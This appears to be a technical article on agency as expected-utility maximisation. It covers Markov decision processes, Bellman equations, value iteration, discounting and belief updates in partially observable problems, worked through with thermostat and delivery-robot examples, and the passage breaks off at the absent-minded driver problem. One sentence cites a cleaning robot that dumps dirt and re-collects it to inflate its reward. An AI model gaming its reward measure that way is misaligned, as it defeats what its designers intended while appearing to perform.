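# Agency as expected-utility maximisation over a transition model, and the assumed boundary between agent and environment

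## Agents, environments and expected utility

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent, on one common definition, is whatever picks the action with the highest expected utility, given a model of how likely each next situation is after each action. The definition fits on one line:

a* = argmax over a of Σ P(s'|s,a) U(s')

Here s is the state, a description of the situation at one moment; a is an action the model allows at that moment; and s' is a possible next state. The transition model, P(s'|s,a), gives the probability that s' comes next, given s and a. U(s') is the utility of s', a number that is higher for states somebody prefers. The sum adds up the utilities of all possible next states, each multiplied by that state's probability. "Argmax" picks out the action that makes this sum largest, and a* is that action. If two actions tie, a* can be either one.

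The sum is an expected value, or an average weighted by probability. In the LessWrong wiki entry *Expected utility agent*, Yudkowsky and alexei give the example of an action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20 points, a 25% chance of one worth 35 and a 25% chance of one worth 45. Its expected utility is 10 + 8.75 + 11.25 = 30. The agent therefore prefers this gamble to a certain 29 points, even though the gamble yields only 20 half the time, and is indifferent between the gamble and a certain 30. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that a perfectly rational agent treats two actions as equal whenever their expected utilities match, however much the spread of their outcomes differs. Such an agent can still be cautious about money. If it values the second thousand dollars less than the first, its utility rises more slowly than the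 amount of money, and it will turn down a fair bet.

Expected utility is an average, so the sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. In their Berkeley lecture *Rational Decisions*, Russell and Song illustrate this with one option that leads to a utility of 0 or 40 and another that leads to 20 or 30. At even odds the averages are 20 and 25, so the second option is better. Squaring every utility preserves their order but changes the averages to 800 and 650, which makes the first option better. The utility axioms specify which preferences can be represented by utilities of this kind.

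### The loop

The formula picks one action, but in most applications the agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent acts again. The environment is everything in the model, other than the agent, that responds to the agent's actions. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, describes this as an exchange of signals in which the agent sends actions and the environment sends back observations and a reward, a number for that step. The paper counts the reward as part of what the agent perceives.

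The paper's example is a game with two coins, in which the player is the agent. The environment is the apparatus that produces the coins, tosses them and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is nothing or one dollar. If the action is a guess at the number of heads, the coins are fair and a correct guess earns the dollar, then guessing one is worth 50 cents on average, because exactly one head comes up half the time. Guessing zero or two is worth 25 cents, because each comes up a quarter of the time. The guess affects only the payment, not the coins, so P(s'|s,a) can vary with the action only if the next state includes the payment.

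"Always guess one" is a policy, a rule that gives either an action or a probability for each action in every situation. A policy may randomise, for example by guessing "one" nine times in ten and "two" otherwise, which earns 47.5 cents on average. Ortega and colleagues explain that mixing gains nothing here because the expected utility of a mixed policy is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its actions, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. So at least one of the best policies never randomises.

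The one-step sum is enough when the rounds don't affect each other, as with the coins. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* presents the rule for agents that act for a single step. When an early action changes which later actions are worth taking, U(s') has to account for everything that may follow from s', and calculating it requires multi-step planning.

### Where the definition comes from

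Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that a gambler should weigh the utility of a prize rather than its cash value. The modern theory dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. Russell and Song also credit the theorem to Frank Ramsey, for his 1931 work. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a person's preferences. Ortega and colleagues call his version, subjective expected utility, the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning.

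In the 1950s, Richard Bellman worked out how to make a sequence of decisions, each affecting the next, by computing the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. In the same decade, operations researchers developed the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a transition model and a reward function. It remains the standard framework for such problems. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* builds a theory of an ideal general-purpose agent on the loop of actions and percepts. It starts from an agent that maximises expected future reward in a known environment, citing Bellman as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern. The paper describes that part as "nothing remarkable", since it restates sequential decision theory in a new form.

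Artificial intelligence adopted the idea as its organising principle largely through one textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*. In *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an ideal rational agent as one that should take whatever action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given its built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived so far. In the second edition, they name the intelligent agent as the book's main unifying theme and define the field as the study of agents that receive percepts (inputs from the environment at each step) and perform actions. Their table of contents dates "the emergence of intelligent agents" from 1995, the year of the first edition. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, gives a similar working definition and calls it characteristic of the literature.

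Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. For them, maximising is what makes an agent *rational*, whereas the one-line definition treats it as what makes something an agent at all. A robot that reliably picks the worse of two actions is a bad agent by the textbook's definition, but under the one-line definition it either has unusual utilities or is not an agent.

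### Prescriptive, constructive and descriptive uses

People put the formula to three different uses, and evidence that supports it in one use may be worth nothing in another.

Used prescriptively, the formula is a standard for what an agent ought to do. Textbooks state it with the word "should", and *Making Simple Decisions* (2011), a lecture from the University of Massachusetts, presents the principle as a formal version of "doing the right thing". The standard applies to the choice, not the result. In an example from Russell and Norvig, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, starts across, and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner. His choice was rational because he had no way of foreseeing the door. Crossing a busy road without looking is irrational, even if the agent's percepts so far contain no truck, because looking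 first was also an available action and had higher expected utility. A University of Washington lecture, also called *Making Simple Decisions*, adds that the agent achieves the best average performance only if its utility function correctly reflects the measure used to judge it.

When the formula is used to build an agent, an engineer specifies the states, actions, probabilities and utilities, and the machine calculates a* and carries it out. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), following Russell and Norvig's classification of agents, gives the example of a robot taxi that scores routes by expected time, cost and comfort and takes the one with the best trade-off. *Foundations of AI*, a lecture from Freiburg, objects that the probabilities require a complete causal model of the world. Even with a model, the calculation can be intractable. Ortega and colleagues note that efficient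 algorithms find the optimal policy of a known Markov decision process, but that no efficient algorithm finds the exact optimum when the process is unknown or the agent sees only part of the state. Builders therefore simplify the problem or approximate the answer. Herbert Simon made a related complaint about economics in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace perfectly rational economic man with a chooser whose information and computing power real organisms could have.

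A system can also meet the standard without calculating expected utility. Russell and Song mention a lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, which plays every move correctly without representing probabilities or utilities. Russell and Norvig give the similar example of a pocket calculator's square-root routine, in which a few lines of code produce the right output for every input with no goal written in them. For larger tasks a lookup table is impractical (they put the one for chess at about 35^100 entries), which is a practical reason to build machines that calculate their choices.

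The descriptive use turns the formula into a test of whether a system is an agent. An observer asks whether the behaviour of an animal, a firm or a program fits the maximisation of some utility function under some transition model. Russell and Norvig were wary of this. In a later edition of their chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, they present the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. They write that one could view a calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would not help anyone understand calculators. Ortega and colleagues make a point more damaging to the test. One can construct an objective that any given policy maximises, so every system would pass and a pass would carry no information. *Agents and Devices* (2018) addresses this problem by comparing two explanations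 of the same record of inputs and actions. One explanation uses the best-fitting goal, and the other uses a mechanical rule from inputs to outputs. The system counts as an agent to the extent that the goal makes the record more probable than the rule does.

A thermostat fits some of these uses and not others. Suppose a thermostat in a cold room can switch a heater on or off. A comfortable room is worth 10 points and a cold one 0, minus 1 point if the heater has burnt fuel. With the heater on, the room becomes comfortable with probability 0.9, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8. With the heater off, the sun warms the room with probability 0.2, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The thermostat switches the heater on, which is the action that maximises expected utility.

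A thermostat does not calculate expected utility. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* uses it as the standard example of a simple reflex agent, which applies a fixed rule to its present percept, in this case to heat if the temperature is below the set point. The constructive account is therefore false of the thermostat, though it may be true of the engineer who chose the rule.

If an installer connects the heater backwards, "on" cools the room and still burns fuel. "On" is then worth −1 and "off" is still worth 2, but the thermostat still switches on. The prescriptive standard still applies, and the thermostat now fails it. Whether the thermostat is an agent in the descriptive sense depends on which test is used. The test in *Discovering Agents* (2022) is whether a system would adapt its policy if the consequences of its actions changed. An existing thermostat would not, so it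 is not an agent by this test. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because designers who knew about the altered heater would probably have built a different thermostat. Whether an ordinary thermostat is an agent remains in dispute.

### What the modeller has to supply

The thermostat results depended on earlier choices about what the symbols meant. The state had to include fuel, because a utility defined on next states could not otherwise have accounted for fuel use. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires the state to include all the information about the environment that can affect the agent's decisions and future interactions, and distinguishes it from the observation, which can omit much of that information. The list of actions is also a choice. *Planning with Uncertainty* assumes that agents know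 what actions they can carry out; if the thermostat could also control a window, it would have different options to compare. Sometimes there is no transition model. Ortega and colleagues observe that when the environment is another agent with its own aims, the chooser has no probabilities to put into the sum, so game theory instead assumes that an enemy will respond as unfavourably as possible and a friend as favourably as possible.

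The formula also doesn't specify whose utility U is. Russell and Norvig insisted in 1995 that outside observers should set the performance measure, because agents asked to rate themselves would delude themselves. But observers can choose a poor measure. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it collects, which can dump the dirt back on the floor and collect it again. The same chapter describes a robot with two squares to look after, which sucks up dirt where it finds any and otherwise moves to the other square. This behaviour is rational if the robot earns one point for each clean square at each step. If it also loses a point for every movement, the same behaviour is irrational, because the robot keeps moving between two clean squares. Garcia uses one function for the utility the agent maximises and another for the utility its designers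 intended. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), a critique of the agent-environment model, denies that environments hand out rewards at all. It argues that certain states are merely more favourable than others, relative to the agent's goals and internal condition.

The same critique lists a clear distinction between agent and environment as the model's first strong assumption. Authors disagree on how to draw this distinction. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* calls the decision-maker the agent and everything else the environment, whereas Garcia includes the agent in the environment, so the agent's own properties are part of the state. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that one could draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways, and argues that whether a system has agency at all is relative to such choices. For example, if the boundary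 includes the heater's burner, the thermostat's action is to release heat, and a broken burner means that the agent has failed to act. If the boundary is at the switch, the burner belongs to the environment, and its breakdowns are part of the 0.1 probability that the room stays cold.

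## The optimal action in a known transition model

The thermostat could choose its action by looking one step ahead, but a robot that can run down its own battery must look further. The theory of Markov decision processes (MDPs) gives each state a value that includes everything likely to follow from it, so an agent that knows these values needs to look only one step ahead.

### The model

An MDP is a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions and P is the transition model. The reward function r(s,a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The MDP is finite if S and A are finite.

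The details of the model vary between papers. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) adds a probability distribution over starting states and lets the reward also depend on the next state. This dependence doesn't change which action is best, because the expected value depends only on the average reward over the possible next states, and r(s,a) can be defined as that average.

Consider a delivery robot whose battery is High, Low or Flat. At each step the robot can work, which delivers two parcels, or charge, which delivers none. Each parcel delivered earns a reward of 1.

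| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Work | 2 | High (0.5) or Low (0.5) |
| High | Charge | 0 | High |
| Low | Work | 2 | Low (0.5) or Flat (0.5) |
| Low | Charge | 0 | High |
| Flat | Either | 0 | Flat |

The delivery robot is a variant of a can-collecting robot in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). When the can-collecting robot's battery dies, somebody rescues and recharges it, and it receives a penalty equal to three cans. Nobody rescues the delivery robot, so flat is an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself and yields no reward. The chapter uses absorbing states to represent the end of a task, which lets the same formula cover tasks that end and tasks that don't.

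The next state's probabilities depend on the present charge and action alone. Hidden states, which the agent cannot fully observe, need further machinery.

### The value of a policy

The agent's objective is the return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot works twice from High, drops to Low, charges, and works again. Those four steps contribute 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 2, or about 5.26.

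Discounting keeps the return finite even if the process never ends. Delivering two parcels at every step forever would give a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so no policy for this robot can exceed that. Without discounting, a robot that charged whenever it was Low would deliver infinitely many parcels, but so would one that also wasted every tenth step, so we could not rank them by their totals. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* avoids infinite totals by giving the agent a finite lifetime. The mathematics here does not settle whether an agent has any good reason to care less about later rewards, which is a question about utility.

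In the most general case, as Grand-Clément defines it, a policy takes the whole history of states and actions and returns a probability for each action. A Markovian policy uses only the present state and the time, while a stationary policy uses only the present state. The simplest kind, a stationary deterministic policy, always takes the same action in the same state. For the delivery robot, such a policy is a short table with one entry per charge level.

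The value of a policy π in state s, written V^π(s), is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. Calculating it directly would mean averaging over infinitely long sequences of events, but there is a shortcut. The return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step onwards. Taking averages gives an equation for any stationary deterministic policy:

V^π(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ Σ P(s'|s,π(s)) V^π(s')

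This is the Bellman equation for a policy, where π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s and the sum runs over the next states. A state's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next.

Under the policy of always working, Flat is worth 0. In Low, the robot earns 2 and then has an even chance of staying in Low, so V(Low) = 2 + 0.45 V(Low), which gives 3.64. In High, V(High) = 2 + 0.45 V(High) + 0.45 × 3.64, which gives 6.61. With n states, there are n linear equations in n unknowns. Grand-Clément writes the general solution using the inverse of a matrix and warns that inverting it takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

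### The Bellman optimality equation

Let V*(s) be the highest value that any policy can achieve from s, including policies that use the whole history and policies that choose actions at random. Let Q*(s,a) be the highest value achievable from s if the agent must take action a first and can choose freely afterwards. If the agent can also choose its first action, it does best by choosing the one with the highest Q*(s,a), so V*(s) is the maximum of Q*(s,a) over all actions a.

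We can find Q*(s,a) by splitting the return into the first reward, r(s,a), and the rest. After taking action a, the agent moves to some state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). Its policy from there may use its memory of s and a, but *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, a textbook, shows that this memory cannot increase the best expected return. For any policy that uses the memory, another policy can start fresh in s' and behave as though it had the same memory. Later states have the same probabilities in both cases because those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The best continuation from s' therefore has value V*(s'), however the agent got there.

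Putting the pieces together gives:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s')

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V*(s') ]

The second line is the Bellman optimality equation. It differs from the equation for a fixed policy only in that the best available action replaces the action the policy prescribes. Because of the "max", the equations for the different states are no longer linear.

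An action is optimal in s if it attains the maximum. The one-line definition of an agent therefore still holds, with r(s,a) + γV*(s') in place of U(s'). This utility depends on the step as well as its outcome, since it includes both the reward for the step and the discounted value of being in s'. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that a "greedy" choice, which considers only the next step, is normally short-sighted. Choosing greedily with V* avoids this problem because V* already includes the long-run consequences.

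### Why the best policy can be so simple

In a finite MDP with γ below 1, there is always a stationary deterministic policy that achieves V* from every starting state. This is not obvious from the definition of V* alone. V* is the most that any policy can achieve from a given state, which leaves open whether the same policy is best for a robot that starts in High and for one that starts in Low.

The proof starts by treating the right-hand side of the optimality equation as an update that takes a guessed value for each state and returns new values. Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any state. For any given action, the updated figures differ only in the discounted average of the next states' values, so by at most γd. The maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between matching entries, so after choosing the best action, the new values still differ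 by at most γd. Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction.

Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, uses the inequality to show that the equation cannot have two solutions. An update leaves a solution unchanged, so the distance d between two solutions would have to satisfy d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d is 0, since γ is below 1. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) uses the Banach fixed-point theorem to show that a solution exists. By this theorem, repeated updates converge to the same values from any starting guess.

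Let π be a policy that takes, in each state, an action attaining the maximum when the solution supplies the values. The value of π is the solution. Grand-Clément compares π with an arbitrary rival policy, which may remember the whole history and may randomise. Suppose the rival acts for one step from s, then stops and receives the discounted solution value of the state it has reached. Its expected total cannot exceed the solution value of s, because that value is the maximum over all actions and, as in the coin game, randomising gains nothing. Repeating the argument gives the same bound if the rival stops after any number of steps n. The solution value it receives on stopping is weighted by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the expected total of the rival's own discounted rewards cannot exceed the value of π.

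The optimal policy is deterministic because averaging over actions never beats the maximum, stationary because nothing on the right-hand side depends on the past or the time, and best from every start because the argument began from an arbitrary s. Other policies may do equally well where actions tie. Grand-Clément distinguishes policies that are optimal for one given start from those that are optimal for all starts. The former can choose bad actions in states they never reach, much as an equilibrium strategy in a game can prescribe bad moves in positions that never arise.

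This simplicity is useful in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A policy that chose treatments partly at random would be hard to explain to practitioners. The theorem means that, if the model is right, practitioners lose nothing by insisting on a fixed rule.

If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. For example, an agent that can name any whole number n for a reward of 1 − 1/n can always do better by naming a larger number. In such cases, *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) shows only that, under its assumptions, for any chosen margin there is a stationary policy whose value is within that margin of the optimal value.

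The condition on γ is needed to ensure that a policy that is greedy with respect to the optimal values is itself optimal. Flemming describes a corridor of three cells, in which an agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the right-hand cell, where the task ends, and 0 for any other move. Without discounting, a step to the left does not reduce the total reward the agent can still get, because it can always come back. Every action therefore has the same optimal value, 1, and every policy is greedy with respect to those values, including one that moves back and forth between the first two cells forever and receives nothing. With discounting, a step to the left has a lower value than a step to the right because it delays the reward.

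### Solving the delivery robot

With γ = 0.9, the robot's optimality equations are:

V*(High) = max[ 2 + 0.45 V*(High) + 0.45 V*(Low), 0.9 V*(High) ]

V*(Low) = max[ 2 + 0.45 V*(Low), 0.9 V*(High) ]

V*(Flat) = 0

Each pair gives the value of working first and the value of charging second. Charging cannot be optimal in High, because it leaves the robot in High one step later and so has only 0.9 times the value of High.

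Suppose that charging is best in Low. Then V*(Low) = 0.9 V*(High), and substituting this into the first equation gives V*(High) = 2 + 0.855 V*(High). So V*(High) = 2/0.145, or about 13.79, and V*(Low) is about 12.41. Working once in Low and then behaving optimally is worth 2 + 0.45 × 12.41, or about 7.59. This is less than the 12.41 from charging, so the supposition is correct, and the optimal policy is to work in High and charge in Low.

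By charging, the robot gives up two parcels, worth 2 in total, but avoids an even chance of losing everything it could have earned afterwards. Always working is worth 6.61 from High, less than half the value of the optimal policy, and 3.64 from Low, less than a third.

One can also reach the solution by improving a bad policy. If the initial policy is to always work, High is worth 6.61. Charging once in Low and then returning to constant work is therefore worth 0.9 × 6.61, or 5.95. This is better than the 3.64 from working in Low, so the improved policy charges there. No single change of action improves this new policy. Flemming proves that this test is sufficient when γ is below 1, because a policy is then optimal if and only if it is greedy with respect to its own action values. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states the test in terms of state values, requiring a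 stationary deterministic policy's value function to satisfy the optimality equation.

Grand-Clément describes another formulation of the problem, which counts the discounted time the agent spends on each action in each state. Starting from High under the optimal policy, the robot spends 6.897 discounted steps working in High and 3.103 charging in Low, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At two parcels per working step, the return is 2 × 6.897, or 13.79 as before. The return is a linear function of these counts, but as a function of the policy's probabilities it involves products and may have more than one peak. The possible counts form a polytope, a flat-sided shape in several dimensions. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners correspond to stationary deterministic policies. This suggests, independently of the contraction argument, why randomising is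 unnecessary.

### Value iteration

The contraction argument also gives a method for computing the values, called value iteration. It starts from any guess and repeats the update until no value changes by more than a set tolerance. Starting from zero in every state, the robot's values change as follows.

| Round | Value of High | Working in Low | Charging in Low | Best in Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
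| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0.000 | Work |
| 2 | 3.800 | 2.900 | 1.800 | Work |
| 3 | 5.015 | 3.305 | 3.420 | Charge |
| 4 | 5.796 | 3.539 | 4.514 | Charge |
| 5 | 6.639 | 4.031 | 5.216 | Charge |
| 10 | 9.560 | 5.469 | 8.181 | Charge |
| 50 | 13.731 | 7.555 | 12.351 | Charge |
| Limit | 13.793 | 7.586 | 12.414 | Charge |

Each round uses the values from the previous round. In the second round, High and Low both have a previous value of 2, so working in Low is worth 2 + 0.45 × 2 = 2.9 and charging is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. In the third round, the previous values are 3.8 for High and 2.9 for Low, so working in Low is worth 2 + 0.45 × 2.9 = 3.305 and charging is worth 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42. Charging is now the best action by a narrow margin, and it remains the best in later rounds.

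When the starting guess is zero, the values after n rounds are the best expected returns for a robot with n steps left before it is switched off. A robot in Low should work if it has one or two steps left, because it won't run long enough to benefit from a full battery, and charge if it has three or more. A robot that knows when it will be switched off therefore needs a policy that depends on the time left as well as on its charge. The theorem guarantees a stationary policy for the process without a deadline, where the prospects from Low are the same whenever the robot gets there.

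The policy is already optimal after three rounds, long before the values converge. The value of Low is then 3.42, and its limit is 12.41. The contraction guarantees only that each round cuts the largest error to at most 0.9 of its previous size. The initial error is 13.79, so it takes 69 rounds to guarantee values within 0.01 of their limits. With γ = 0.99, that guarantee takes 946 rounds. Grand-Clément notes that the computation most algorithms need grows with 1/(1 − γ), so problems with γ close to 1 are harder to solve.

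### How the discount factor changes the answer

The robot's best action in Low depends on γ. Charging in High is never best, so the robot works there whichever action it takes in Low. Low is worth 4γ/((1 − γ)(2 + γ)) if the robot charges there and 4/(2 − γ) if it works there. The two values are equal when 3γ = 2, so charging is better when γ is above 2/3 and working is better when γ is below it. At exactly 2/3, both actions are worth 3.

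At γ = 0.5, for instance, the optimal policy is always to work. High is then worth 3.56, but a robot in Low would have to wait a step to get there, which halves the value to 1.78. Working in Low is worth 2.67. The robot knows as much about its battery as before and faces the same future losses, but the lower γ gives those losses less weight.

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Working earns 2 and charging earns 0 in either state, so the robot works until its battery is flat. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls such an agent "myopic" and notes that it would do as well as any other if its actions affected only the immediate reward. This was true of the player guessing the number of heads, because the guess never changed the coins. But the delivery robot's actions also change its charge. Starting from High, the myopic robot lasts four steps on average, two at each charge level, and delivers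 eight parcels before it stops for good. A robot that charges in Low works on two-thirds of its steps in the long run, averaging 4/3 parcels per step. It passes the myopic robot's total after about six steps and keeps delivering indefinitely.

### Optimal relative to a model

An action is optimal relative to a model. Suppose a second engineer believes that working in Low flattens the battery only one time in fifty and otherwise leaves it Low. In that model, working in Low is worth 16.95 and charging is worth 15.75, so the optimal action is to work. Working is best whenever the chance of going flat is below about 6.8%. Both engineers have solved their equations correctly, and only tests on the battery could show which has the right probabilities. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats the unknown environment as a major problem that remains after the known case is solved.

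The definition also doesn't specify how the robot finds its action. If it stores Q*, for example, it can pick the action with the largest entry without consulting the transition model. In larger problems, the exact answer may take too long to compute. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts the number of states in backgammon at about 10²⁰ and estimates that the computers of its day would need thousands of years to solve the Bellman equation for the game.

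The equations also do not identify the agent. Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that V* and Q* can change depending on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment.

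## States, actions and memory

In writing the delivery robot's equations, the modeller assumed that the charge level captured everything useful about the robot's past, and chose a list of two actions and the length of a time step. These decisions come before any optimisation, and changing them can change which action is optimal.

### The Markov property

A state has the Markov property if, once we know the present state and action, earlier states and actions make no difference to the probabilities of what comes next. For every possible history,

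P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

and the same holds for the expected reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, not on the process in the world, because the state has to include every aspect of the past that matters for the future. The same robot can therefore satisfy the property under one description and violate it under another.

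Suppose that half the robots in a fleet have new batteries and half have old ones, and ignore any ageing during the period modelled. When a robot works in Low, a new battery goes flat 2% of the time and an old one 50% of the time. If the state records only the charge, a robot picked at random has a 26% chance of going flat the first time it works in Low. If it has worked in Low once without going flat, the chance falls to 18%, because its survival is evidence that the battery is new. After two survivals it is 12%. The state is Low and the action is "work" in all three cases, but the probabilities differ, so the Markov property fails.

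A modeller who leaves out battery age and uses a 26% chance of going flat will conclude that every robot should charge in Low, since working there is better than charging only if that chance is below about 6.8%. This is correct for robots with old batteries. But a robot with a new battery would get 16.95 from Low by working, and gets only 12.41 by charging.

Adding the battery's age to the state restores the Markov property. With two age categories, the model has six states instead of three. If the modeller records age in months, up to sixty, it has 180, and adding ten temperature bands would raise that to 1,800. Each state needs its own estimated transition probabilities and its own entry in the policy. The robot also needs a way to find out its battery's age.

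If the robot cannot find out its battery's age, the modeller can take the whole history of actions and percepts as the state. This state always has the Markov property, because each new history contains the old one and adds only the latest action and percept. The robot still doesn't know the battery's age, but the chance of the battery going flat is now 26%, 18% or 12% depending on the history, which is the best prediction the robot's experience allows. However, the number of histories grows exponentially. With two actions and two possible percepts at each step, there are over a million histories after ten steps and over a trillion after twenty. The robot also loses the short table of actions that made the optimal policy convenient, because no history occurs twice in one run.

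### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a more compact way to handle a state that the agent cannot see. It adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and a function O(s',a,o) that gives the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s'. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) divide the agent into two parts. One part keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state of the world, and updates it after every observation. The other part is a policy that chooses an action based on the belief state.

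If b(s) is the present belief, the new belief after taking action a and observing o follows from Bayes' rule:

b'(s') = O(s',a,o) Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s) / Pr(o|a,b)

The sum over the states the world might have been in gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The observation function then weights each prediction by how probable the agent's observation is in that state. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total probability of that observation, makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

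Suppose the delivery robot has a gauge that reads "high" or "low" and is right 80% of the time, except that it goes blank when the battery is flat. The robot has just charged, so it is certain that its charge is High. It works once, which leaves it in High or Low with equal probability, and the gauge reads "high". The weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for High and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for Low, so the robot's belief in High is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. It then works again, and the gauge again reads "high".

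| Charge | Old belief | Prediction after working | Weighted by a "high" reading | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.762 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.238 |
| Flat | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

The weighted column adds up to 0.42, the probability of a "high" reading, and dividing each entry by this total gives the last column. If the gauge had read "low", the belief in High would have fallen to 0.167.

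Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a correctly updated belief state is a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that once the agent has the belief, no further detail about its past would improve its predictions or raise its expected reward. The belief state therefore has the Markov property even though the observation does not, and the optimality equation applies with beliefs in place of states.

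With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy for this robot is to work after charging, work once more if the gauge then reads "high", and after that charge regardless of the reading. Working is worth the risk only if the belief in High is above about 0.77, and the second "high" reading leaves it at 0.762. High is the most probable state after both the first and the second "high" reading, so a robot that acted only on the most probable state would treat them the same way. Starting from High, the optimal policy is worth 10.86. A robot with no memory, which works on "high" and charges on "low", gets 10.04, partly because it sometimes charges a full battery. With a perfect gauge, the robot would get 13.79.

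The model needs no special category for actions that gather information. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, nearly everything an agent does both changes the world and gives the agent information. For the robot that doesn't know its battery's age, working in Low earns two parcels and also tests the battery. Their example shows that an agent can learn even from seeing nothing new. A robot in a row of four cells recognises only the third, which is its goal, and cannot tell the other three apart. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If it starts out believing that it is equally likely to be in any of the other three cells, and twice tries to move east without seeing the goal, its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from one third to 0.736.

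The drawback is that even two states allow infinitely many possible beliefs. The delivery robot needs only a few because each charge makes it certain of its state again, but most problems have no such reset.

### Choosing the actions and the time step

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows actions at almost any level, from setting the voltages in a robot arm's motors to deciding whether to go to graduate school. A time step can be any stage at which the agent makes a decision and need not be a fixed interval. The chapter describes the choice as more art than science, but the task limits it. An arm that must move quickly and smoothly needs direct control of its motors and up-to-date readings of its joints. For a vat of bacteria, the agent can choose a target temperature and leave the heating element to a simpler controller.

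These choices can reverse the optimal action. Suppose the delivery robot can change activity only once every six steps. The battery behaves as before, and γ is still 0.9 for each original step, or 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 for each decision. "Charge" now means sitting at the charger for six steps, although the battery is full after the first. "Work" means working for six steps unless the battery goes flat. From Low, working is worth 3.64 and charging is worth 0.53 × 6.61, or 3.51. This robot should work until it goes flat, whereas the robot that chose at every step should charge.

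If the robot could also choose "charge for one step, then work for five", charging first would again be best, because that action would earn 5.54 from Low in the first six steps alone. The optimal action is only the best one on the list, so changing the list can change which action is optimal even when the battery stays the same.

Finer steps give the agent more chances to react, but they make the problem take more computation to solve. If the modeller divides each step into ten, γ must rise from 0.9 to about 0.9895 to give the same weight to the same delay. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which governs how much computation most algorithms need, then rises from 10 to about 95. If the modeller leaves γ at 0.9, a delay of one original step multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, well below the two-thirds at which charging in Low becomes worthwhile.

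### The absent-minded driver

An agent computes each new belief from its previous one, so it has to remember what it believed. Game theorists use the term "perfect recall" for the more general assumption that an agent never forgets what it has observed or done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) examines decision problems in which this assumption fails.

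A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any outside aid to memory, such as a tally on the dashboard.

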